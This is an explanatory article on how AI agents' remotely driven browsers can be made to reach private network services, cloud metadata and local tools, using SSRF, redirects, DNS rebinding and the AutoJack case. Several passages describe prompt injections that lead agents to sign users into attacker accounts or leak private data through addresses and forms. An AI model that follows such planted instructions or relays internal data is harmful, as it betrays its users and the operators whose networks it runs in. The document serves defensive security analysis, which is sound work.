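# Private-network access through remotely driven browsers for AI agents

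## What a remotely driven browser is and what its host can reach

A remotely driven browser is a real web browser, usually some version of Chromium, that software controls on instructions from a person, program or AI agent elsewhere. Companies run these browsers so that agents can read pages, fill in forms and click buttons on sites built for human users. The browser runs on a machine inside someone's network, often alongside databases, administration pages and development tools that the network's owner never made public. Whoever controls the browser may be able to send requests to those systems and read the responses.

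Suppose a customer asks a company's web assistant to open `http://localhost:8080` and summarise the page. The assistant's browser runs on the company's server, so the address leads to that server rather than to the customer's laptop. Port 8080 on the server may hold an administration page with no password, because whoever set it up assumed that only someone on that machine could open it. The browser would load that page, and the model would summarise it for the customer.

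A flaw of this kind became public on 27 August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of offering tools to AI models. The tool took a web address from its caller, checked only that it was a well-formed http or https address, passed it to a browser component and returned the fetched document. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), the Croatian record of the same flaw, adds that any caller could obtain pages reachable only from the host, including the host's cloud credentials. The flaw scores 8.6 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed no login and no help from a victim, and the harm was limited to what the attacker could read. Version 0.9.12 removes the tool instead of fixing the check.

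### The parts and where each one runs

The requester is whoever supplies the instructions or content that decide where the browser goes, which in the example is the customer. The operator is the company, which runs the browser and owns the network around it. The customer's words go to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model produces text, some of which is structured commands, such as an instruction to navigate to a given address. It does not connect to the page itself.

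Control software, such as the widely used browser automation library Playwright, turns the command into browser actions. Playwright's *BrowserType* documents several ways to start or connect to a browser. The `launch` method starts a new browser on the machine where Playwright runs. The `connect` method attaches to a browser that another Playwright process has already started, possibly on a different machine, and `connectOverCDP` attaches to a running Chromium-based browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol.

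That protocol, CDP for short, is the interface behind Chrome's own developer tools. Chrome DevTools describes it as a set of commands and events, sent as JSON messages and grouped by subject, such as the page's contents, the debugger and the network. When Chrome is started with a remote-debugging port (9222 in most examples), it accepts requests there to list the open tabs or to open a new one at a chosen address. Another command returns a screenshot. A requester who can get an address opened can therefore usually get the page's contents back through the same channel.

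The browser may be on yet another machine. By default, OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents on one's own hardware, launches a browser on the same machine as its central process, the gateway. OpenClaw's *Remote and hosted browsers* also describes two ways to use a browser on another machine. The gateway can forward commands to a "node host", a helper process on the machine that has the browser, or use a remote CDP mode to attach to a browser that is already running. OpenClaw's example configuration has one such running browser at 10.0.0.42, a private network address, and others at commercial providers that rent browsers by the session.

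### Addresses, ports and names

An IP address identifies a machine on a network, and a port number identifies a program listening on that machine. In `http://127.0.0.1:9222`, the address is 127.0.0.1 and the port is 9222. Most addresses lead to the same place from anywhere on the internet, but where a loopback or private address leads depends on where it is used.

A machine uses a loopback address to send packets to itself. *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) explains that a packet sent to any address beginning with 127 stays inside the sending machine, and that such addresses do not legitimately appear on any network. In practice, software uses `127.0.0.1`, or `::1` in IPv6, and the name `localhost` stands for either. At the packet level, a developer who makes a service listen only on loopback is right to think that no other machine can connect to it.

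Private addresses belong to an organisation's internal network. Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Address Allocation for Private Internets*, list three ranges:

- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255

Anyone may use the private addresses defined in RFC 1918 without asking, so 192.168.0.1 is one machine in a café and a different one in a bank. Routers between organisations should not carry packets sent to these addresses. RFC 1918's examples of suitable machines include airport departure displays and cash registers. People have come to treat the fact that such machines can't be reached from outside as protection, but RFC 1918 was written to save scarce addresses and keep routing manageable, and its security section is a single sentence saying that it does not address security. It does allow private machines to reach outside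 services through a gateway that relays their requests. A remotely driven browser can act as a gateway in the other direction, relaying requests from outside to private machines.

The range 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 also matters here. According to *Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* (Cotton, Vegoda and colleagues, 2013), routers may forward packets with private addresses within an organisation but may not forward packets with addresses in this range at all. Cloud providers commonly put their metadata service at an address in this range, and a machine can use that service to fetch its own configuration and sometimes its credentials.

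People mostly type names, which the browser must turn into addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS) before it can connect. Each DNS answer carries a time to live, the period for which the browser may reuse it. A domain's owner decides the answer, so a public name can resolve to 127.0.0.1. The answer may also depend on where the query comes from. Rekhter and colleagues suggest that an organisation run one name server for outsiders and another, with the full list of internal machines, for insiders. A browser inside the network can then find services by names that don't resolve outside it.

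What a connection can reach depends on the machine that opens it, not on who requested it. The packets leave from the browser's machine and carry that machine's address. They contain no record that a customer abroad or a web page's author chose the destination.

Playwright's `exposeNetwork` option changes which machine a remote browser's requests leave from. When a developer adds it to `connect`, the remote browser can use the network of the machine running Playwright, either all of it or only selected addresses such as loopback. If Playwright is running on the developer's laptop, a browser in a data centre can then test a website that exists only on that laptop, because requests for `localhost` go through the laptop.

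| Arrangement | Where the browser runs | Where `localhost` leads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, local control | The gateway's machine | The gateway's machine |
| OpenClaw, node host | The machine with the node host | The machine with the node host |
| Remote CDP to a rented browser | The provider's machine | The provider's machine |
| Playwright `connect` with loopback exposed | Any machine | The machine running Playwright |

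### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

The flaw in the opening case is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a machine inside a network send a request that the outsider could not send directly. Feng (2026), in *imprvhub mcp-browser-agent 0.8.0 Server-Side Request Forgery*, reports nearly the simplest form it can take in a browser tool. The attacker gives the tool's navigation function an address, and the server sends the request there, whether the address belongs to an internal or external system.

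The underlying problem is older than the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

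Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its owner and its user, when it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a confused deputy. A remotely driven browser is in the same position, because the requester chooses the destination but the browser connects from where the operator placed it in the network, with the operator's access.

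Hardy considered having the deputy check the name it receives but was not satisfied, partly because the directory held sensitive files besides the billing file, and partly because someone with proper access might have good reason to send output there. Both objections also apply to remotely driven browsers. Private services are numerous and change often, and an operator whose agent is testing a half-built website wants it to open localhost. OpenClaw handles the second difficulty with a setting, now off by default, that permits private destinations. According to OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, versions before 2026.4.14 could open private addresses by default where users expected a block.

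Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user hands the program a token, so the program never applies its own permissions to a name supplied by someone else. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents. A web address, by contrast, grants no access by itself. Anyone can write one down, and the access comes from the machine that connects to it.

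### How a browser differs from a URL fetcher

SSRF can happen without a browser, through a URL fetcher, which is a small program that requests an address and returns the text. OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026) describes a vulnerable fetcher in PraisonAIAgents, a toolkit for building agents. Before version 1.5.128, the fetcher passed any address to an ordinary HTTP client unchecked. The client also followed redirects, which are replies that send it to another address, so a request to a public address could end at a private one. The advisory recommends resolving the name, refusing private ranges, and either not following redirects or checking every new target. The fix is short because the fetcher makes all its requests from a few lines of code.

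Browser requests come from many sources. Loading a page triggers requests for images, frames and scripts, and the scripts can then make their own requests, open popups or navigate the tab to another page. A site can install a service worker, a script that handles requests in the background. Chromium sometimes opens connections in advance, based on predictions of what the user will want next. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* acknowledges that redirect hops, a popup's first request, service worker traffic and some background requests can bypass OpenClaw's page-level checks.

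A browser also keeps cookies and logins, so it may already be signed in when it reaches a private service. The agent can then click, type, run code in the page and read the result. This can give the requester nearly the same access as someone sitting at the machine, whereas a fetcher only returns one document. For remote set-ups, OpenClaw equates browser control with operator access to whatever the browser's profile can reach.

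### Who chooses the destination

In the opening example, the requester gave the instruction directly. Direct instructions are the easiest to trace because they arrive through the operator's own interface, and an operator who requires logins knows which account sent them.

The person using the agent may also be innocent, because the attack can come through prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and take it as an instruction. Agents read web pages, so anyone who writes one can try this. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security firm's account of its tests on several unnamed products, describes a page with a hidden injection. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened a login link from the page and silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. In other tests, the agent fetched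 data from a site where the user was logged in and leaked it through the next address it opened. The testers found that the models' refusal training did little to stop the attacks. These tests targeted ordinary websites, but the PraisonAIAgents advisory lists both a direct prompt and injected text in a crawled page as ways to make the agent fetch an internal address on a private network.

A script in a web page can set the destination of a request without influencing the model. The browser runs the script as it would any other page's, and the script's requests start from the browser's machine. The model may never receive the address, so instructing it to refuse private addresses or inspecting the commands it issues won't stop these requests.

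When the model acts on a page, the page can determine where the browser goes next. Corgea's *OpenClaw's browser act interactions could bypass private-network navigation checks* reproduces an advisory about such a case. OpenClaw refused direct commands to open private addresses, but an action on a hostile page, such as a click, could trigger navigation to a private address after the check had finished. A later command could then read what had loaded. The caller had to be an authenticated user of the browser controls. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw.

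### DNS rebinding

A script normally cannot read replies from other sites, because browsers enforce a same-origin policy that keeps sites apart. DNS rebinding gets round this by changing the address behind a name while the page is open. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes the sequence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The browser looks up a name that the attacker owns. The attacker's name server answers with a public address and a very short time to live.
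2. The browser loads a page from that public address and starts running its script.
3. The time to live runs out, and the browser's stored answer expires.
4. The script asks for something else from the same name. The browser looks the name up again, and this time the answer is a private or loopback address.
5. The browser connects to the private service at that address and lets the script read the reply.

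The last step works because the browser identifies a site by its protocol, name and port. All three are unchanged, so the browser treats the script as still talking to its own site. The timing is not always dependable, because browsers, operating systems and name servers all store DNS answers, sometimes for longer than the attacker would like. GitHub notes that many people dismiss the attack as unreliable for this reason, although tools exist that automate it. The attack also fails against a private service that uses HTTPS, because the service's certificate will not match the attacker's domain name.

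An attacker can use the same switch, without needing a script, against software that checks an address before the browser opens it. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858* describes an agent's `web_fetch` tool that resolved a hostname once and approved it because the address was public. The tool then passed the browser the hostname instead of the approved address, so the browser looked up the hostname again and could receive a private address.

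## How a request from outside reaches a private service and brings back its contents

A small company's website might offer an agent that summarises web pages. When a visitor pastes in a link, a browser on one of the company's servers opens it, and a model writes a one-paragraph summary. The browser's server has the address 10.0.0.5. Another server, at 10.0.0.20, runs a status page on port 8080 that lists the company's internal services, their software versions and their latest errors. The status page has no login because the company assumed only its staff could open it.

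The company's firewall drops any connection from the internet to port 8080, so a visitor who tries the status page from home gets no answer. The visitor can still reach it through the company's browser, either by giving the agent the private address or by giving it a public page that sends the browser there. A script in a public page can also contact the status page in the background.

### Direct navigation

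The visitor asks the agent to summarise `http://10.0.0.20:8080/`.

1. The visitor's message travels over HTTPS to port 443 on the company's public website. The firewall allows this, as it must for any visitor.
2. The model reads the message and produces a navigation command containing the address. The control software passes the command to the browser.
3. The browser opens a connection from 10.0.0.5 to port 8080 on 10.0.0.20 and requests the page.
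4. The status page answers. Its log records a visit from 10.0.0.5.
5. The control software extracts the page's text and gives it to the model, which writes that all services are running except billing, which cannot reach its database.
6. The website sends this summary to the visitor as the answer to the message in step 1.

The rule about port 8080 did not apply because it covers connections from the internet, and the only connection from the internet went to port 443. The connection to port 8080 ran between two of the company's own servers inside the network, so it did not need to pass through the firewall. Even if it had, the rule does not cover its source address, 10.0.0.5. The summary then left over a connection that the firewall had already allowed, and the firewall's log would show an ordinary visit to the company's website.

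INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) describes the same route in mcp-webresearch, an MCP server that gives a model a browser for research. Its `visit_page` tool checked an address's protocol but not its destination, so the browser would open loopback and metadata addresses and the tool would return their contents to the model. In this case the attacker chooses the address through prompt injection, and the user may not know.

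A GitHub user, fredluz, reported a similar flaw in a command-line browser tool under the title *SSRF and local resource access via unrestricted URL handling*. Three of the tool's commands passed any address straight to Playwright. In fredluz's tests, one command opened a service on localhost and a file on the machine's disk, since Chromium accepts file addresses as well as web ones.

### A public page that leads to the private address

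If the company now refuses any address that begins with 10, the visitor can put up a public page and ask for a summary of that instead. The company's software approves the public address, but the visitor, who wrote the page, can influence where the browser goes next.

A redirect can send the browser to a private service without a click. The public server replies that the page has moved to `http://10.0.0.20:8080/`, and the browser goes there. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the standard that defines how browsers tell websites apart, describes redirects as "instructions from remote servers". OSV's *CVE-2026-54018* (2026) records a case in Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface. Its page loader checked the address the user supplied, but Playwright then followed a redirect to an internal address, even with local fetching switched off in the settings. Version 0.9.6 fixed this. The redirect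 requires no decision by a model, because the loader takes the address from the user and the redirect from the server.

A frame, an area of one page that displays another, also loads without a click. If the visitor's page includes a frame with the status page's address, the browser will fetch the status page while loading the rest. A script can also open the address in a new window.

Links and forms usually require the agent to act, and the model may be unable to predict where its action will lead. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents commonly receive a page as an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of its headings, buttons and other elements. Playwright's snapshot gives each element a reference such as `e12`, and the model's click command contains that reference instead of an address. The click might follow a link, send a request to another site or delete an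 account. The page's scripts and the site's server determine the result, so the software around the agent can't predict it.

Blocking the navigation command therefore does little by itself. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. A search engine would not list the company's status page, but an attacker can link to it from a hostile page.

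With all of these, the browser still opens the connection itself, and the status page's log still records 10.0.0.5. The page's author chose the destination, though in the example the visitor is both author and requester.

### Background requests and WebSockets

A script can also contact the status page without opening it, either by calling `fetch`, the browser's function for making web requests, or by adding an image whose address points to the private server. The script's author chooses the destination, and the browser opens the connection. Neither the model nor the control software has to do anything after the public page has loaded.

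Open WebUI had this problem too. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3653* (2026), the loader checked a page's main request but let through every other request the page made. The developers had assumed that only the requested page needed checking. If the operator had switched on the Playwright loader, which is off by default, any logged-in user who could submit an address or trigger a web search could exploit the flaw. It was harmless where the browser had no route to internal services. Version 0.11.0 fixed it.

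A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. Browsers let a page open one to another site. Here the browser does send the private service an Origin header naming the site whose script asked for the connection. The WebSocket standard, in the edition published by greenbytes, leaves it to the server to refuse unwanted origins. If the status page offers live updates over a WebSocket and ignores the header, it will treat a script from the visitor's site like any colleague's browser at 10.0.0.5.

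Chrome's Local Network Access permission can now block some background requests from public sites, but most private services depend on an older rule that limits what a script may read.

### What the same-origin policy stops

That rule is the same-origin policy. Barth defines an origin as the combination of a protocol, a host and a port, so the status page's origin is `http`, `10.0.0.20` and `8080`. The visitor's public page has a different origin, and so would another service on port 8081 of the same server. A script may read documents from its own origin, but generally not from another unless that server opts in, usually through Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) response headers.

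Barth's introduction gives almost exactly the company's situation as a reason for the policy: a script from a malicious server should not be able to read a document on an honest server behind a firewall. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet technology, explains why the policy would still be needed if browsers left out cookies, and with them the user's login, when one site contacts another. A server behind a firewall may rely on the firewall instead of cookies, and a browser on the same network can connect to it without any login. The company's status page is a server of this kind.

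If the visitor's script fetches the status page, the request reaches the service and the service responds, but the browser keeps the response from the script. Some information still gets out. A page can display an image from another site and read its height and width, and it can detect which services exist. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a testing tool that uses fetches, images and WebSockets to look for open ports on the visitor's machine and local network. WebSockets are its preferred method for localhost because they succeed or fail quickly and clearly.

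WebSockets are also an exception to the reading rule. Schneider writes in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* that they "are not restrained by the same-origin policy". Once a server has accepted the connection, the script can read whatever the server sends. DNS rebinding also bypasses the rule by making the private service appear to have the hostile page's own origin.

The policy probably limits the Open WebUI flaw more than its advisory suggests. OSV calls the flaw "a read primitive, not a blind one", because the loader returns the finished page to the user, including anything a script has written into it. But a script can add a private service's reply to the page only if the browser lets it read that reply, which requires the service's permission, an accepted WebSocket or a trick such as rebinding. The published test doesn't show how often this would work, because it passed stand-in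 request objects, one for each type of resource, to the checking code instead of running a real browser against a real service.

### Why the controller can read the page anyway

The same-origin policy separates websites from one another, but not from the person using the browser, who can read two tabs and copy text between them. The controller, meaning the control software and whoever gives it commands, has the same access as that person. Developer tools need this access so that a developer can inspect any open page, and agents use the same tools.

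Chrome DevTools Protocol's *DOMSnapshot Domain* documents a single command, `captureSnapshot`, that returns the full tree of elements on a page, including those inside frames. Playwright's server for AI models sends the model a text snapshot of the page when a tool runs. Its tools can also take a screenshot, run JavaScript in the page and show the full details of one network request. In step 5 of the example, the control software needed only the text.

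Script evaluation gives the controller more access than a page's own scripts have. When the controller runs JavaScript in the status page, the script runs with that page's origin, so it can read the contents without a cross-origin request. CDP can also set up a separate script environment inside a page, and a copy of its reference hosted by React Native lists an option to give that environment "universal access". A site can restrict scripts further with a Content Security Policy, a list of what may run on its pages. But *Class EvaluateCommandSettings*, from the documentation of Selenium, another browser automation library, shows that the controller's evaluation command by default bypasses the policy's ban on turning text into code.

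The difference matters most with frames. If the visitor's public page contains a frame showing the status page, the visitor's script can't read what is in it. The agent can, and it may include the text in its summary. (Some services send a header that forbids other sites from framing them, in which case the browser leaves the frame empty.)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested a similar case with no attacker. They placed a page of made-up private data in a frame on another site's page. Then they gave BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, a harmless request, such as summarising the whole page and writing the summary into a text box there. With each of three models, data from the frame ended up in the outer page in every run. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, without planted instructions, no data moved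 between them.

In the status-page example, the attacker is the one asking, so the contents come back in the agent's answer. An attacker who only wrote the page doesn't receive that answer and needs another way to get the data out. In Trail of Bits' tests, agents leaked data through the addresses they opened, even when limited to a list of approved sites. The agent looked up a non-existent name that included the stolen data under an approved domain, and anyone able to watch unencrypted DNS traffic could read it.

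Planted instructions can also make the agent write the data into a page. Wang and colleagues had agents handle private data on one page and then visit a second page containing an injected instruction to copy that data there. When the researchers wrote the injections by hand, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 copied the data in 3% to 42% of runs on imitation Reddit threads, depending on the kind of private page. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole form, it did so in 81% to 100% of runs. The private pages included bank accounts and email, but text from an internal status page could leak in the same way once it is in the agent's history.

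Several researchers want to give agents a same-origin policy of their own. Trail of Bits proposes keeping a list of the sites whose content has entered a conversation. If the list held one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and if it held more, the agent could send no requests at all. Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard tracks where data came from and asks the user before the agent writes one site's data into another. Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong thing to track, because an agent can leak private account details by posting them in a public comment on the same site, while many legitimate tasks involve moving data between sites. Their system, SPIDES, labels individual parts of a page as confidential or untrusted.

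None of these proposals would stop the visitor in the example, because they protect users from hostile pages and here the user is the hostile party. Trail of Bits' list of sites is empty when a conversation starts, so the agent may open any address. SOPGuard checks what the agent writes into web pages, but the summary goes into a chat. Zverev and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy.

### Effects that need no reply

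An attacker who wants to change something may not need to read the reply. The same-origin policy offers little protection against this because it restricts reading much more than sending. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that a ban on sending information to other sites would also ban links between sites. Browsers therefore let a page send other sites ordinary GET requests, which ask for a page, and POST requests, which submit data.

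Afek, Bremler-Barr and Noy (2019), in *Eradicating Attacks on the Internal Network with Internal Network Policy*, distinguish simple requests from complex ones, which have custom headers or an unusual content type. The browser sends a simple request immediately and only blocks the script from reading the response. Before a complex request, it sends a preflight, a short message that checks whether the other server will accept the real request, and it sends the real request only if the server's reply allows it.

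Suppose the status page has a "Restart billing" button that sends a simple POST request. A script on the visitor's page can send the same request and restart billing. The script can't read the confirmation, but the visitor doesn't need it. If the server required a custom header, the browser would send a preflight request first. The server would not approve it, so the browser would not send the restart request.

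The header would not protect the button from the agent. If the agent opens the status page and clicks the button, the request comes from the page's own origin and needs no preflight. An attacker who can direct the agent's clicks can therefore do whatever the page allows its users to do.

Afek and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of request against home networks. A script could use simple requests alone to control devices, such as smart televisions, that accepted commands in that form. Their attack on home routers needed a complex request, so they used DNS rebinding to get past the preflight. The script told the router to open a port to the internet and ignored the router's reply. The attack worked on 75% of the routers they tested, all supplied by internet providers in their region. Browsers have tightened their rules since 2019, but the attack shows that a request can do serious harm even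 when the attacker never reads the reply.

Attackers can target agent tools as well as use them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), versions of Playwright's MCP server before 0.0.40 did not check the Origin header on incoming connections. A web page open in a user's browser could use DNS rebinding to reach the server on that user's machine and invoke its tools, including those that drive a browser.

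OSV's advisory on background requests in Open WebUI states that the flaw gave no write access, which looks optimistic. The loader let through every background request without checking it, and the same-origin policy would not have stopped a simple POST to a service like the status page.

The table assumes that no destination check, proxy or browser permission intervenes.

| Route | Is the model involved? | Can the contents be read? | Can state be changed? |
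|---|---|---|---|
| Direct navigation to a private address | Usually, to issue the command; not if a loader takes the address from the user | Yes, by the controller | Yes, if the agent clicks or types on the page, or if merely opening the address has an effect |
| A public page leads there | For clicks and for forms the agent fills in; not for redirects, frames or windows opened by script | Yes, by the controller, once the private page has loaded in a tab, window or frame | Yes, especially through a form |
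| Background requests and WebSockets from script | No | By the script, if the service permits it, accepts a WebSocket or falls to DNS rebinding; then by the controller, if the script writes the contents into its page | Yes, through simple requests and WebSocket messages |

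## What private services expose, and the AutoGen Studio case

Many services on loopback and internal addresses have no login because their developers, like the company with its status page, assumed outsiders couldn't open them. Some only display error messages, but others let anyone who connects get cloud credentials or start programs.

### Why many private services have no login

Leaving out a login used to be reasonable for a service that listens only on loopback. The developer is often the only person using the machine, so a login would mostly be a nuisance. Microsoft's AutoGen Studio, a web-based tool for assembling and trying out AI agents, is a typical example. It listens on localhost by default. Microsoft calls it a research prototype and leaves authentication to developers who build a finished application.

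Cloud metadata services lack a login for another reason. A newly started machine has no credentials and gets them from the metadata service, so the service can't require credentials. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* explains that machines use the service "without needing additional authorization". Providers rely instead on the service's address, which only software on the machine should be able to reach.

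Some local servers accept requests from public websites on purpose. A thread on the LangChain forum, *LangGraph CLI cors issue*, concerns a tool for building agents whose interface is a public website and whose server runs on the developer's machine at 127.0.0.1. The server has to send CORS headers to let the website read its replies. The easiest setting lets every website read them. g0w6y (2026), in *fix(dev): restrict default CORS origins and WebSocket allowed origins to localhost*, reported that the developer server in Google's Agent Development Kit for Java used this setting by default, so the same-origin policy did not stop other websites from reading the server's replies. A separate setting let pages from any origin open WebSockets to it. Google merged g0w6y's fix, which limits both settings to localhost by default, on 3 July 2026.

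### Developer servers, admin pages and agent control services

A developer server runs an unfinished website on the developer's machine, and its error pages often include source code and settings. Admin pages show similar information about live systems, usually with buttons for restarting services or editing accounts. A requester who gets an agent's browser to open either kind of page can read it and, if the agent will click, use its controls.

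Agent control services can be more dangerous, because they are built to start agents and their tools. Many of those tools are ordinary programs, so a caller who can choose the tool may be able to run any command on the machine. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports three flaws in one such service, Paperclip. They exposed data and, in two of its deployment modes, let attackers run commands without logging in.

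### The browser's debugging port

The browser an agent drives can itself be a private service. If Chrome runs with a remote-debugging port open, any program that can connect to the port can send CDP commands without a password. That program has as much control over the browser as the agent's own software and can copy the browser's cookies.

Chrome normally opens the port on loopback only. To drive the browser from another machine, an operator has to make the port reachable over the network, as with the browser at 10.0.0.42 in OpenClaw's example configuration. Any other machine that can reach that address can then connect too, unless a firewall or a proxy with a login blocks it.

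Recent versions of Chrome refuse WebSocket connections to the port from web pages unless the operator allowed the page's origin when starting the browser. Ordinary programs can still connect, since they don't have to send an Origin header. A requester could also have the driven browser open its own debugging address as a page, which would show the titles and URLs of the open tabs.

### Cloud metadata services

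Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two versions of its metadata service. Version 1 answers any plain GET request, the kind a browser sends when it opens a page. If a browser running on an AWS machine opens the right address, it gets the machine's configuration as text, including temporary credentials for any role attached to the machine. Anyone with those credentials can do whatever the role permits.

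AWS added version 2 in 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how it works:

1. Software on the machine sends a PUT request, which browsers never send just to open a page.
2. The service replies with a secret token, valid for up to six hours.
3. The software includes the token in a header of each later request for metadata or credentials.

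Opening the metadata address in a browser therefore fails, because the browser sends a GET request with no token. Links, redirects, frames and images fail for the same reason. A script on a public page can try to send a PUT request or add a header, but either makes the browser send a preflight request first. Preflights use the OPTIONS method, and AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* lists only GET and HEAD as allowed in requests for metadata.

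Google Cloud uses a fixed header instead of a token. Its metadata server denies any metadata request without the header `Metadata-Flavor: Google`, which Google Cloud describes as a sign that the sender meant to request metadata. The header isn't secret, but a browser doesn't add it when opening a page, and a script on another site can't add it without a preflight. The server does answer requests to its bare address without the header. According to Google Cloud's *Detect if a VM is running in Compute Engine*, software can use that reply to check whether it is running on Google Cloud, so a requester could learn the same from a page visit.

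AWS argues that requiring a fixed header stops only attackers who control nothing but the address. Its analysis found many SSRF flaws that also let the attacker set headers, and it considers requiring a PUT request and then a token strictly better. AWS is comparing its own design with the kind its competitor uses, but the argument is sound. Both designs are weak against a remotely driven browser if its controller can run JavaScript with the metadata service's own origin, because the controller can then choose the method and headers without a preflight. A page that has used DNS rebinding can do much the same unless the service checks the Host header.

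Two other protections in version 2 do little against a browser on the machine itself. The service refuses to issue a token if the request includes an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which proxies commonly add and browsers don't. It also sends the token in a packet that by default can travel only one network hop, which keeps the packet on the machine but doesn't stop a browser there from receiving it. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives the limit as two hops on machines started from the Amazon Linux 2023 image, so that software in containers can obtain tokens. That software could include an agent's browser.

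This protection depends on version 1 being off. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists a "token optional" mode, in which a machine answers requests of either version. In that mode, a page visit works as it did before 2019. AWS originally left both versions on by default. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS would change the default from mid-2024, and quoted AWS's chief evangelist, Jeff Barr, as saying that the full benefit comes only when version 1 is disabled. Amazon Linux 2023 images require version 2 unless an operator switches version 1 back on. Before turning off version 1 on older machines, operators can check a counter of the requests that use it. AWS also marks credentials with the version that issued them, so an operator can write a policy that rejects any from version 1.

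Google had a similar gap. According to GitGuardian's *Legacy metadata endpoints should not be explicitly enabled*, two early versions of Google's metadata service did not enforce the header, and Google shut them down in 2020.

CERT.hr warned that callers of the tool in CVE-2026-81093 could obtain the host's cloud credentials. This is true on an AWS machine with version 1 of the metadata service enabled. On an AWS machine that requires tokens, or on Google Cloud, opening the metadata address should return an error, but the tool would still expose every other unprotected page the host can reach.

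### AutoJack

In June 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published an attack on AutoGen Studio that they named AutoJack. In the attack, a web page opened by an agent started a program on the developer's computer. The researchers described it as research, and The Hacker News (2026) noted that Microsoft had reported no use of it by real attackers.

The researchers ran the demonstration on one Windows workstation, with AutoGen Studio listening on port 8081 of localhost. The same machine ran a small page summariser they had built with AutoGen, the toolkit AutoGen Studio is built on. The summariser took an address from the user and had an agent open the page in a headless browser, which has no visible window, and summarise the content. The researchers also wrote a hostile page containing little besides a script.

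When they gave the summariser that page's address, the model only had to open the page in the browser. The page's script then ran and opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio started the Windows calculator on the desktop under the developer's account. An attacker could have chosen a more harmful program.

Microsoft attributes the attack to three weaknesses in the WebSocket through which AutoGen Studio manages MCP servers:

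- **Trust in localhost origins.** The service was meant to accept connections only from pages whose origin was `http://127.0.0.1` or `http://localhost`. Microsoft argues that a page in a browser on the same machine passes this test.
- **No authentication on this path.** AutoGen Studio's login check skipped all MCP addresses, because its designers expected the WebSocket code to make its own check. That code never did. A developer could turn on logins through GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase and protect the rest of the interface, but the MCP WebSocket would still accept anyone.
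- **A command taken from the request.** MCP servers are often local programs, so AutoGen Studio has to start them. It read the program's name and arguments from the address of the WebSocket request and ran them without checking that the program was an MCP server.

The maintainers changed the WebSocket so that it no longer accepts a command in its address. A client must first send the command in a separate POST request, and AutoGen Studio stores it under a random identifier. The client then opens the WebSocket with that identifier, and AutoGen Studio rejects unknown identifiers. The maintainers also removed MCP addresses from the list that the login check skips.

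When logins are on, a hostile page's POST request now fails because the page has no valid token. When logins are off, the page might still be able to send the request, but it would also need the identifier. If the server returns the identifier only in its reply, the same-origin policy should stop a page on another site from reading it. Neither change limits which programs a legitimate caller may start, so Microsoft recommends that developers add a list of approved programs.

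### Would the origin check have stopped the attack?

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness does not match how browsers behave. Microsoft writes that anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity", and The Hacker News repeats the claim. But a browser takes the Origin header from the page's address, regardless of which machine the browser runs on. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) defines the header as the origin of the code that opens the connection. In its example, a script from www.example.com connects to a different server, and the header contains `http://www.example.com`.

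Microsoft gives the address of its hostile page as attacker.example, so the header should have contained that name. A working check would have refused the connection, whether the browser belonged to an agent or a person. But the calculator did appear, and there are a few possible explanations.

The page may really have come from a localhost address, since all the parts ran on one workstation and Microsoft calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept". But browsers include the port in the header unless it is the default (80 for http), and the two approved origins have no port. An exact comparison would therefore accept a local page only if it came from port 80, and would reject AutoGen Studio's own interface on port 8081.

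A looser comparison that checked only the start of the origin would accept local pages on any port. It would also accept a public site whose name starts with "localhost", and an attacker could set up a subdomain with such a name.

The demonstration used a browser, but another kind of client could also have passed the Origin check. Fette and Melnikov warn that non-browser programs can send a false Origin header, and Microsoft includes agents that run their own code among those at risk.

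The most likely explanation is that AutoGen Studio never applied the check to this WebSocket. The WebSocket code Microsoft quotes reads the command and starts the program without checking the Origin header. The list of approved origins may have been a CORS setting, which has no effect on WebSockets.

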